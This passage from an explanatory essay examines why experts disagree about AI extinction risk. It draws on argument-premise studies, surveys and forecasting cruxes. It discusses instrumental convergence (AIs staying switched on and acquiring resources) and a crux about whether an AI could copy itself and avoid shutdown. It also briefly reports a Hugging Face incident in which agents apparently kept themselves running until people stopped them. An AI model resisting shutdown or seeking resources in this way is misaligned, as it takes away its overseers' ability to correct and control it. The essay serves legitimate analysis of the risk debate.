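| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
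| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and about the future account for two thirds of the root disagreements, though they make up less than two fifths of the premises. The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. In one pair, for example, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried about extinction, argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

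LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AIs could repair the damage done by a bad one. Settling the first question would also resolve four of their other disagreements. It makes sense that they disagree about superintelligence, since nobody can check how one would behave the way they can check what a current model can do. Across all the views studied, pessimists most often describe a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. Optimists most often say there's no credible path to superintelligence soon, and some add that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

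The table probably understates how much people disagree about facts, because speakers often mention uncontroversial ones to support what they say next, which lowers the share of facts that are disputed. The thousands of pairs also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so a guest with an unusual view appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues corrected for this and still found an excess of causal disagreements of between 6 and 17 percentage points. They can't correct for the selection of guests, whom one podcaster chose out of personal interest.

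Values were a minor cause of disagreement, though this depended on the topic. They accounted for about a third of guests' disagreements about AI companions, because people who agreed that a chatbot reduced loneliness still disagreed about whether that was worth having. Extinction leaves less room for disagreement about values, since nearly everyone is against it. But the study covers what people think AI will do, and to decide on precautions they must also weigh a sick person's chance of a cure against the risk to everyone, or decide whether unborn generations count. Two people who agreed on every causal question could still disagree about a halt for those reasons.

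Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people hold the views they express, so temperament could still play a part. An anxious person and an easygoing one might each express their temperament as a claim about how fast AI will improve. After controlling for topic, the researchers found that optimists and pessimists argued from much the same mix of facts, forecasts and values, though pessimists used slightly more premises.

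### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about ideas from AI safety and found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with them. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that certain steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal, so very different AIs would tend to take them. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of it, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", as Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) recounts. The least concerned experts tended to see AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that might escape control.

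The survey can't show that the disagreement comes from ignorance among the less worried. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and an engineer may have thought hard about machines resisting shutdown without knowing the term for it. Besides, reading articles on AI safety barely raised the concern of Field's experts, and the 11 sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project kept their estimates after weeks of discussion.

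People who worry about AI risk may also know too little about the sceptics' case, because careful versions of it are harder to find. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that critics mostly make their case in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it. This fits Sempere's worry about a one-sided search for arguments. The paper tries to correct the imbalance by reconstructing three popular arguments step by step.

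The first is *Nature* and Lennard's charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One of its premises is that such talk raises investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues grant that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry about extinction.

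Even a perfect version of this argument would not change p(doom), since a real danger can distract people from other dangers. The Checkpoints for Intervention argument, that people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe, does concern that probability, and it is close to what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about. Someone who wants to change a sceptic's estimate would do better to discuss whether people would notice each checkpoint and act on it in time than to explain instrumental convergence again.

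### What each side said would change its mind

The 22 participants in the 2023 project also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates, and concentrated on those that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the worried group would be reassured if it was no. The participants expected even a top crux to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030 or came from their different starting views.

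A shared crux can also work in an unexpected way. Suppose Mei puts the chance of AI doom at 25 percent and gives such a finding an even chance of arriving by 2030. She would go up to 40 percent if it came and down to 10 percent if it didn't. Omar puts the chance of doom at 0.1 percent and gives the finding a 10 percent chance. He would go up to 0.55 percent if it came and down to 0.05 percent if it didn't.

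| | Mei | Omar | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| If testers report the ability | 40% | 0.55% | 39.45 |
| If they don't | 10% | 0.05% | 9.95 |

Omar has revised his estimate proportionally far more than Mei has, but the alarming result still widens the gap between their estimates, so an onlooker might wrongly conclude that he had ignored the evidence. He would now support a precaution that breaks even at 0.5 percent, which he would have opposed before. The finding could therefore lead them to agree on some policies even as their estimates move further apart.

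The Hugging Face incident partly meets the participants' crux, and many sceptics in 2023 would have thought it unlikely so soon. But the agents didn't show that they could keep themselves running against a determined effort to stop them, and people did stop them. Mei may see the incident as most of the evidence she was waiting for, while Omar may see it as a fault that engineers found and repaired. The project's participants had at least agreed beforehand on the question and on who would answer it.

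Koçak and colleagues think research can narrow causal disagreements and time will settle some forecasts. That is reasonable for LeCun's claim that abilities will arrive gradually, because testers can record how much each new model improves and whether existing safeguards still work on it. Research and time help less with Yampolskiy's claim that any failure with a superintelligence would be the last, because testing it directly would require such a failure to happen.
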